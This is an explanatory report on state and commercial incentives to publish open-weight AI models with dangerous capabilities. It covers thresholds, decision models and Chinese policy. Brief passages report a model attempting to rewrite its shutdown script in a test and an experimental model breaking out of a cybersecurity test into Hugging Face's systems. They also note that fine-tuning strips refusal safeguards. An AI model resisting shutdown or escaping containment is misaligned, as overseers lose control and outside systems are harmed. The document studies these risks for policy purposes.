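# State and commercial incentives to release open-weight AI models at dangerous capability levels

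## What open weights are and which capabilities count as dangerous

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Companies in China and the United States publish such models, and some governments encourage them to. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from the Stanford HAI institute, found that state support has contributed substantially to the growth of open-weight models in China but is not guaranteed to continue. The dispute over publishing weights concerns the most capable models. If a model can give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, publishing its weights makes that help available to anyone who can run it.

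### Weights, services and source code

Training a large language model means adjusting its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until the model handles text well. The weights are stored in very large files and contain whatever the model has learned about language, programming or chemistry.

Users of a closed model send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return answers, so users never receive the model's files. Requests may come from a chat application or through an API, a channel that lets other software query the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better. This training also happens on the developer's machines. The developer decides who gets an account, can see the requests and answers, and can quickly change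 or withdraw the model.

People who download a model's weights can use it without going through the developer. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own servers and keep sensitive data in-house. A research group can fine-tune it without asking permission. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages that a team in Singapore built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another company can host the model on rented or owned hardware and sell access to people who lack the machines to run it. Many developers also offer their own hosted version, so the same model may be available both as a service and as a download.

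People often call these models "open source", a term that *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes as imprecise shorthand. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable instructions from which anyone can rebuild the program. Weights are not readable in that way, and the nearest equivalent to source code would be the training data and the code that turned it into a model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that include the weights, the training data and the training code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Such releases are rare among leading models. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none supplied the required information about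 training data.

Licences also vary. DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, whereas Moonshot AI requires companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement above a $20 million threshold. Such terms matter to businesses but are a weak safeguard against misuse, since a person planning a crime has little reason to respect a licence. Lambert also notes that courts have not yet tested many of the conditions.

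### Why a release is final

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, a company that publishes its own models' weights, so the point does not come only from critics of openness.

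Open weights are hard to withdraw because people can copy them. Hugging Face, a site where developers post weights, can delete a model's page, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. Determined ones will look for a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can't see where the copies have gone. Copies also make it hard to fix a flaw discovered after release. The host of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, while the publisher of an open model can only release a new version and hope that people switch.

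An open-weight release also leaves out much of what keeps a commercial chatbot safe. Developers filter requests and answers, check who their customers are and watch accounts for patterns of abuse, all on their own servers. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, DeepSeek acknowledges this problem in a December 2026 risk policy and now turns these safeguards off when testing every model it plans to publish. In a Concordia AI test that ChinaTechNews described in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

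The remaining safeguards are inside the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the released weights retain this behaviour. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can remove the refusals. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken them by accident. Most people lack the skill or the wish to remove refusals themselves, but Tse and colleagues point out that they don't need to, because a capable team can do it once and publish the altered model for everyone else.

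Leaving hazardous material out of the training data holds up better, because a user cannot recover knowledge that the model never acquired. Tse and colleagues rate it among the most durable defences, though not a complete one. The developer also has to do this before training, when it may not yet know how capable the model will be.

### Three kinds of dangerous capability

If nobody can undo a release, the developer has to judge the danger beforehand. Many use capability lines to judge this, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or must stay unpublished. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at "Critical" it requires safeguards even during development. These rules may change. According to Axios'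 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold, the upper threshold for cyberattack capability. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step.

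The fear with chemical and biological weapons is that a model could supply expertise an attacker lacks. OpenAI warned of this in June 2025 and a month later released ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks for users, with a High rating for biological risk, as Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's tests in this area include tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people gain through experience and that written instructions tend to omit. Evaluators would therefore worry more about a model that can explain why a procedure went wrong than about one that only repeats a textbook.

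Loss of control is harder to define, and its red lines are less settled than those for weapons. According to Liu, DeepSeek takes it to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The shutdown test mentioned above is a small, contained example of this behaviour. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it put autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running unaided, among the areas that still needed research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed clear, usable red lines for such abilities as work to be done.

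There is also disagreement over whether publishing weights worsens the third danger, loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their open-weight framework because they see no substantial evidence that it does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. They describe the literature fairly, but it is thin, so the lack of evidence should carry limited weight. Their own account of irreversibility applies fully to loss of control, because if a published model turned out to resist shutdown, its developer could not withdraw the copies.

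OpenAI set its capability thresholds for models that it serves itself. It could sell ChatGPT Agent at the High level because it could surround the model with monitoring and filters. A developer that releases weights for download can't do this, so Tse and colleagues argue that the thresholds for open-weight models may need to be lower. An ability that is tolerable in a monitored service can then count as dangerous in a downloadable model. A single release reaches ordinary users, skilled programmers, professional teams and well-funded organisations at once, and the developer can't exclude any of them. The developer must also judge the model by what the most capable of these groups could make of it after modification, rather than by how it behaves on the day of release.

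### Absolute and relative lines

OpenAI's Critical threshold is absolute. A model crosses it by having a specified capability, regardless of what other companies have released. A relative threshold depends on how the model compares with others. DeepSeek's new policy relies heavily on comparing each release candidate with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, although it also includes red lines, which play a smaller role.

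The case for comparison rests on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out an early framework for measuring it, with a baseline that includes closed models and older technology such as web search. If a would-be attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, releasing another model adds little risk, and withholding it would deprive legitimate users while protecting almost nobody. An absolute line, applied strictly, doesn't account for what is already available.

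However, the risk an open release adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. A closed model with the same abilities may be less useful to an attacker because it refuses some requests and its developer may be watching. An open release that only matches the closed frontier in ability can therefore add considerable risk, though it adds less if the closed model's safeguards are easy to get around. Few developers have done the work needed to tell these cases apart. According to Tse and colleagues, most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

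Small increases in risk also add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises the risk of some harm by no more than 5% over what existing models allow. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases in a row could each comply and together raise the risk by about 63%. Competing developers could therefore pass a dangerous capability level without any single release looking reckless.

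On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. That figure is for general capability, so the lag in hacking or biology may be different. But Astra has already crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, so a model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous.

An absolute line avoids that drift. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports such a line, asking developers to tie release to concrete, testable safety criteria and to withhold any model they cannot release safely. But it is hard to specify what "safely" requires. Tse and colleagues add that this depends partly on the world outside the model, so the same ability may be acceptable in a society with strong cyber defences and screening of DNA orders but unacceptable in one without them. A developer who publishes weights openly cannot choose which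 societies receive them.

### Who publishes open weights

The *Artifacts Hub*, an index from the newsletter Interconnects, lists 817 open-weight models from 270 organisations. Far fewer organisations work near the frontier or have the money to reach it, and these are the main ones at the end of 2026.

| Developer | Country | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
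| Alibaba | China | Qwen family |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M3 |
| Meta | United States | Llama family, Muse Spark Open |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron family |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss |

Google and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed and publish smaller ones. Elsewhere, Mistral in France has published weights since 2023.

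In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. An intruder could also use an open-weight model for tasks that commercial models refuse.

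Open-weight models spread capabilities beyond a few firms to defenders, researchers and countries that could never afford to train their own, but also to attackers. This raises the questions of who gains from releasing a model with dangerous capabilities and who would stop them.

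## How a developer weighs opening a model

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to compare what it would gain from wide use with what it could earn by selling access. It may also have to pay for some of the harm the release causes. A one-line rule can combine these three amounts. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real company, but they help show what could change a developer's decision.

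### A simple decision rule

In this illustration, a developer opens a model when

A + S − λH > P

A is the value of wide adoption to the developer, for example from programmers who get used to its tools and improve the model for free. S is any reward the state gives for openness. H is the expected extra harm to other people if the weights become public. The developer bears only a share of that harm, λ (lambda), through lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation. P is the profit from keeping the model closed and selling access to it.

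If A = 60, S = 10 and H = 500, in any unit of money, and the developer bears 2% of the harm, opening the model is worth 60 + 10 − 10 = 60. A developer well behind the frontier might earn only 20 from a closed model, because customers can buy a better one elsewhere, so it opens the model. A developer near the frontier might earn 90 by keeping its model closed, and so does that instead.

| Developer | A + S | λH | Value of opening | P | Choice |
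|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the frontier, bears 2% of the harm | 70 | 10 | 60 | 20 | Opens |
| Near the frontier, bears 2% of the harm | 70 | 10 | 60 | 90 | Closes |
| Behind the frontier, bears 12% of the harm | 70 | 60 | 10 | 20 | Closes |

The danger is the same in every row. The developer near the frontier would keep its model closed even if it bore none of the harm, because 70 is less than 90. A closed model is therefore poor evidence that its developer worries about misuse. The developer behind the frontier also hardly responds to danger. If it bears 2% of the harm, it would keep its model closed only if H rose more than fivefold, to above 2,500. With H at 500, it would do so only if it bore more than 10% of the harm.

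This particular developer changes its decision at that 10% share. The share that would produce the best decision for society is different, because open models also bring the public gains that the developer doesn't collect.

The example also keeps A fixed as the model improves, which is doubtful because a stronger model would also attract more users as a free download. A developer that catches up with the frontier will switch to closed release only if the profit from selling access grows faster than the value of adoption.

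### What pushes developers towards opening or closing

There is some evidence that developers are less likely to open a model when it is further ahead of existing open models. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared major language models by their scores on a common benchmark with a 100-point scale. When a model led the best existing open model by 10 points, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. This is a correlation, and the January 2025 study predates most of the Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026. Alibaba's later decision to keep a flagship closed fits the pattern.

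Habibi measured the lead over the best open model, not closeness to the overall frontier. Once a rival releases an open model that is nearly as good, customers have less reason to pay for a closed one, and P falls. One company's release can therefore push others towards opening their models.

Habibi also modeled a profit-seeking firm that chooses between faster technical progress, helped by outside contributors, and immediate income from selling access to its AI model. In this analysis, firms with a medium share of the products that could use the AI model are the most likely to open it. A small firm needs the income, while a dominant one gains little from outsiders because its own resources are large. A firm with a big lead may want to slow the open-source community, so its calls to restrict open models could serve its own interests as well as safety.

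*Open Weight Durability* (2026), a blog post, goes further and argues that a Chinese lab probably would not publish a model that beat Claude or GPT. It attributes today's open releases to temporary conditions, including overinvestment in AI and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead. This is one writer's prediction, but the decision rule would give the same one if P rises steeply near the frontier.

This result doesn't depend on money. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a winner-takes-all race in which each developer cares only about its technical progress relative to its best rival's. Opening a model brings help from the wider community but also helps competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader stands at 100 and a follower at 70. If the follower opens, it might gain 5 from the community while the leader, who has little to learn from a weaker model, gains 2.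 The gap shrinks from 30 to 27. If the leader opens instead, it might gain 5, but the follower could gain 15 from studying a better model, and the gap shrinks to 20. So when everyone else is closed, the follower has reason to open but the leader does not.

Mladenovic and colleagues assume that developers know these gains in advance and that the gains add up. They leave harm to outsiders out of the payoffs, which amounts to setting λ to zero, so a follower in their model would publish a dangerous system as readily as a harmless one.

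The value of adoption, A, is harder to estimate. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats it only as reputation. A developer that opens its AI model gives up its negotiated share of the revenue and receives a reputational gain that grows with the model's performance. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate the value using data from Hugging Face and developers' documentation. In their framework, companies choose how open to be, other developers choose which AI model to build on, and what those developers learn improves the next generation of models. By their preliminary estimates, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so they conclude that companies must be counting on later gains.

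They inferred those later gains, however, rather than observing them. They assumed that companies choose sensibly and worked out how large the future benefit would have to be to justify the choices. Their figure would therefore also include the effect of any motive missing from their model, which could include a government's favour. The later gains are also uncertain. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) considers a competitor that enters after an established developer has chosen how open to be. Openness makes the established developer's model cheaper for customers to adapt, but in Jamison and Yu's summary of the trade-off, it may also strengthen competing developers.

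### Adding harm to the calculation

Two models from July 2026 include harm explicitly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a private laboratory that maximises profit minus the share of harm it bears, much as in the rule above. Most of the paper, though, is about what would be best for society. It compares four options: access only through a controlled service, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions.

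Each option was best under some assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases and controlled access in 18.3%. These shares are weak evidence about the real world, because Commey chose the input ranges for illustration, and widening or narrowing them moved the share for controlled access between 7.7% and 32.3%. The results are more informative about how misuse by casual attackers affects the choice. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the range with the least such misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

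A company's preference between open and closed release can differ from society's in either direction. Controlled access protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent, so a company may keep a model closed when opening it would do more good. It may also release a model too readily when doing so hurts a competitor and people outside the company bear the harm from misuse. Commey attributes both errors partly to weak liability.

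*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of a release as a race over software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a working exploit, while a defender has to find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both sides get a better AI model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. In this race, giving defenders the AI model first helps them more than either releasing it immediately or keeping it from everyone. For the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate release.

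The result depends on strong assumptions. A panel of five AI-simulated experts estimated what each model can do, and the analysis assumes that attackers stay a full generation behind until the window closes, with no leak and no rival release. It also assumes that the laboratory counts the defenders' entire gain as its own. That gain is 3.48 in the model's units, compared with a loss of 1.2 from the 24-week delay. A laboratory that counted only 2% of the gain, like the developer in the example above, would value the same head start at about 0.07, too little to justify the delay.

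### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous weights become public as soon as one capable developer publishes them, so the most willing developer decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this causes problems even among people with good intentions. They imagine several agents who all want the common good and each estimate the value of an action with random error. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest tends to be too high, and the agent who made it goes ahead.

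Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, and that each of n developers independently has a probability p of misjudging the release as acceptable. One developer holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one releases is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers judge independently and each has a 10% chance of being wrong (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one is wrong is 65%. With five developers it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%.

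Only developers that have the dangerous capability and might release it count toward n. When a capability first appears, n may be zero if the few companies that have it keep their best models closed. Both n and the chance of a mistaken release grow as other developers catch up.

The 65% also assumes that the developers judge independently. If all ten used the same test and always reached the same verdict, they would act as a single developer, and the chance of a release would fall to 10%. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged separately otherwise, it would be about 38%. Real developers probably fall between full independence and full agreement, since they run many of the same benchmarks but have different commercial interests. But a shared test that overlooks a danger raises p for every developer, and if p reached 50%, the chance of a release would be 50% even if they always agreed.

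All of this assumes good intentions. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes in a footnote that self-interested agents can also go wrong, because what benefits them can differ from the common good. The developer behind the frontier in the decision rule is such an agent. If it bears 2% of the harm, it publishes even when it estimates the danger perfectly, so the 65% figure may be too low for commercial developers.

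Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including shared information, a majority vote and a higher bar for acting alone. To set the higher bar, each agent asks what it should believe if it turned out to be the most optimistic of the group. In their worked example, one of four agents should act only when its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as affecting all agents, when those who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. The reply is right about agents who make that correction, but a developer that bears 2% of the harm has little reason to make it.

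A different objection is that acting alone has mostly been good for the world. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on Bostrom and colleagues' own concession that much recognised progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is reasonable for most open releases, where a mistake usually means a poor product. It is weaker for a model that could help build a biological weapon, because the developer cannot recall the weights and one failure could outweigh many successes.

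### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Having more rivals should make each developer more careful, but it also gives each one an excuse to release its model, since holding back seems to achieve nothing if another company is going to publish an equally dangerous one. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* makes a version of this argument against American restrictions. It points out that the companies publishing near-frontier weights are mostly beyond the US government's reach, and that a lab can revoke access only for its own customers.

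This argument lowers H in the decision rule. If there is a probability r that an equivalent model will be released anyway, and a second copy of the capability does no further damage, the expected extra harm is (1 − r)H.

The argument is soundest when an equivalent model is already available to download, because r is then known rather than forecast. The argument then amounts to the marginal-risk comparison, on which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records broad agreement. OpenAI had such a case when it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, because open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot already performed comparably on tests of biological tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on those tests.

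A new model that scores about the same as a public one can still add risk, though, if the people who might misuse it couldn't run the older model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, as Commey notes, so most individuals can't run it. Releasing a smaller model with the same dangerous skill would make that skill available to many more people, even though K3 is already public.

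In Commey's formulas, the effect of an open release depends heavily on who is looking for a substitute. In the paper's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers find another route to the capability after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years. After one year, an open release has therefore raised the chance of having the capability by about 39 percentage points for those attackers, 50 for the defenders, and nearly 100 for casual attackers with no other route. The claim that people would have got the capability anyway may be true of a foreign intelligence service but false of almost everyone else. If a hostile state already has an equivalent, withholding the model won't remove that capability and may leave defenders worse equipped. But if casual misuse would be severe enough, controlled access can still be the better choice, however quickly the state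 finds a substitute.

The argument is weaker when it rests on a prediction that a rival will release a model. If the rival's release is a year away, there is still a year to patch software or improve the screening of DNA orders. The prediction can also be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues recount how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, but kept quiet. When war came, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

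Equivalence is also hard to establish at the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while those of a new frontier model may be unfamiliar. A developer can study how people have misused a capability that closed models have offered for a year, but has no such record for a capability it is the first to release.

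The argument fails in another way when everyone relies on it. Suppose a new law made each of two developers behind the frontier bear 20% of the harm. With the other numbers as before, opening would be worth 70 − 100 = −30, so each would keep its model closed and earn 20. But if each thinks the other is 90% likely to publish an equivalent model, each counts only a tenth of the harm, 50, as the result of its own release, and bears 20% of that, or 10. Opening is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 again, so both publish.

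Each developer correctly predicted that the other would publish, but neither would have published if each had expected the other to hold back. Together they took account of only 100 of the 500 in harm. In this example, a developer publishes if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to publish. The incentive may be stronger in practice, because a rival's free model also reduces what a closed model can earn. A policy like DeepSeek's, with tiers that loosen as rivals release models, similarly makes one company's decision depend on the others'.

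A developer that bears only 2% of the harm would have published anyway, so none of this affects its decision. The argument matters most for developers that would otherwise hold back, and they would need some assurance that their rivals will hold back too. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a large group of American microbiologists managed this in 1974 by agreeing to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference the following February. But the microbiologists were scientists in one country, whereas AI developers are commercial rivals, and the leading ones are split between China and the United States.

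## How the Chinese state rewards open release

In the decision rule, S is the reward a state gives a developer for opening its model. Support counts towards S only if the developer would lose it by keeping the model closed. The Chinese government has favoured open source in its AI plans since 2017, and Chinese AI companies receive a good deal of public help. Little of that help seems to depend on publishing weights, so S may be small in China.

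### What the plans promise

China's cabinet endorsed open-source AI before today's language models existed. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) lists "open-source and open" as one of its four basic principles. The principle covers sharing research among companies, universities and institutes, and exchanging technology between civilian and military users. The plan provides for open-source software and hardware platforms. It sets a target of 400 billion yuan for the size of the core AI industry by 2025, but it has no budget for openness and relies largely on existing public funds and private capital.

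In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a more specific policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus, for putting AI into almost every industry. It commits the state to supporting open-source communities and finding ways to evaluate and reward contributions to them. The only reward it describes is academic: universities should give students course credit for open-source work and count it among the achievements of their staff. That reward depends on openness, but it goes to students and academics, who don't decide whether a company publishes its flagship model. The policy also promises more public investment and procurement for AI in general, but it specifies no sums and no preference for open models.

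Eight government agencies, led by the industry ministry (MIIT), then applied AI Plus to factories. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) calls for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem by 2027. The agencies plan to back a set of open-source projects, draft licences suited to AI, and bring cloud companies and open-source communities together so that more of these projects reach industry. They also plan developer conferences and campus tours. The document also sets numerical targets, including 1,000 industrial AI agents and 100 datasets, but none for open models.

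In March 2026, China's legislature passed the current Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the plan promises "extraordinary measures" in support of AI and other advanced technologies. The website Tech Jack Solutions reports that the plan explicitly supports open-source AI communities. However, the plan's list of AI research priorities consists of chips, basic software, model design, interpretability and data security, and does not mention open release.

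Official encouragement can still help a company when it comes without funding. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, notes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) that people who can tie a project to Xi's words have an advantage in regulatory fights and major grant applications. A company that publishes weights can therefore cite a decade of official language in its favour, although a company with a closed model can cite the same plans' language on industrial upgrading or security.

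### Where the money goes

MIIT and the other agencies encourage local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce the cost of developing and using AI. Each locality sets the amounts. The document doesn't reserve the vouchers for open models or for developers that publish weights, so a company wouldn't lose them by closing its model.

Much local help comes in kind. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, lists office space, faster logistics, some computing and telecoms resources, and access to city and provincial leaders, which people in the industry often describe as the most valuable. These leaders are accountable for jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, and a successful closed developer would serve those goals just as well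 as an open one.

A Stanford HAI brief found that some local governments increasingly offer money and other support specifically to AI organisations and projects that work with open-source communities. This is the closest thing in the public record to a direct state reward for open release, but the brief gives no totals, and a company can work with such communities without publishing its best model.

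Public bodies are also customers. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report that Stanford HAI cites. Open weights suit such customers, but a developer could also install a closed model privately for them without publishing the weights.

DeepSeek is the clearest case of state money reaching a named open-weight developer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, refused outside investment for years. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that a state fund for the chip industry was leading the company's first outside round. *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) reports that the round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). But in July, Fortune (2026) listed a different state investor, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, alongside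 the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

None of these reports gives the state's share. The Decoder (2026) reports that Liang personally put in about 20 billion yuan. If that counts towards the total, all the other investors, public and private, together supplied a little over 30 billion. The state's AI fund invested directly and kept its votes, while other investors had to join through a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights and with their money locked up for five years.

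Liang had told investors before the round that DeepSeek would keep building open-source models, so the state fund presumably knew about that policy when it invested. It may have wanted to reward the policy, or just to own a stake in one of the country's best AI companies. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as having no conventional business model, with a valuation that rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite it as a national champion. If so, DeepSeek's S could be large without appearing in any budget. But the state might keep supporting DeepSeek as a champion even if the company withheld a dangerous model, and might even use its votes to make the company withhold it.

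According to Graylin and colleagues, central and local governments are both seeking shares in AI start-ups, but firms that plan to expand overseas often resist because state ownership can count against them there.

### What the state wants from openness

The government wants businesses to adopt AI quickly. Under AI Plus, it aims for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Free weights make adoption cheaper, since a manufacturer can adapt an existing model to its own machines without paying for each use.

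Officials also want to depend less on American technology. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and within weeks Xi Jinping told leading scientists that China could not get core technologies by buying or begging for them. Xi returned to the theme at a meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025, where he stressed the need for better domestic chips and software, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). China's dependence extended to AI models. After ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Stanford HAI. A strong Chinese open model gives these laboratories a domestic base to work from.

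Chips remain the harder problem, and DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan is the first since the American export controls on advanced semiconductors. Open models help Chinese chipmakers because an engineer at Huawei can download a popular model and tune it to Huawei's processors. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Huawei and several smaller chipmakers showed computing clusters labelled as tested or ready for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others. MIIT and its partner agencies also promote "all-in-one machines", which are servers with a Chinese model preinstalled.

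Openness also improves China's standing abroad. AI Plus treats AI as an "international public good" and includes help for developing countries, an implied contrast with American export controls and closed models.

Most of these aims don't require the most capable model to be public. A factory usually needs a model that is good enough and cheap. A developer could license its weights privately to a chipmaker or to domestic companies. Keeping the best model private would do more harm to China's standing abroad, since part of the appeal is that Chinese companies appear to share their best work. Even so, a somewhat older or smaller open model would keep many foreign users. The state's reasons for favoring open models are therefore a weaker argument for publishing a dangerous one than the general tone of its policies might suggest.

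### Did policy cause the open releases?

Chinese companies under the same state plans have made different choices about open release, which suggests that policy alone did not determine them. Baidu, one of the country's largest technology companies, kept its leading models closed for years after the 2017 plan, and its chief executive was among China's strongest advocates of proprietary models. In June 2025 it released its Ernie 4.5 models openly, a change Stanford HAI attributes to competition from successful open models. Alibaba later moved the other way and kept a flagship model closed, although official support for open source had become more explicit.

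The timing also fits the view that state praise followed success. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and appears to have had little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 model had attracted wide attention. The detailed open-source provisions of AI Plus came months later, and the state fund invested later still. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to the report by Graylin and colleagues, writes that Beijing and its advisers made openness more central to their AI policy after seeing the reaction to V3.

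Chinese lab leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. This is weak evidence by itself, because they have reasons to tell foreign visitors that officials leave them alone, but it is consistent with the record of which labs opened which models, and when.

The Chinese state did more to help companies develop models than to encourage them to release the weights. It trained many engineers, funded research and supported the construction of computing centres, all of which helped open and closed developers alike. Companies had their own motives for releasing weights, including attracting users, recruits and investment.

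The state's reward, S, may matter little. In the decision rule's illustrative numbers, S is 10, and without it the developer behind the frontier would still open its model, with 50 in favor and 20 against. S would have to exceed 40 to change the choice of the developer near the frontier. Vouchers and campus tours are unlikely to raise it that far, but a state that became a major owner and customer might be able to, if it wanted to.

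State attention also has drawbacks for a company. Stanford HAI cites reports that the authorities restricted travel by some DeepSeek executives, and mentions the crackdown on Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020. A developer that relies on official favour has to consider that the government's priorities may change.

### What Xi's speech settled

Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended in person. Analysts abroad were watching for any change in policy on open weights. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) addresses the subject with an appeal to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Xi's concrete pledges were 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with six international groupings, and access for 30 countries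 to a Chinese weather-warning system. He offered no money to companies that publish weights and made no promise about future models.

Some of the press took the speech as a firm commitment anyway. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) described it as a vow to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models.

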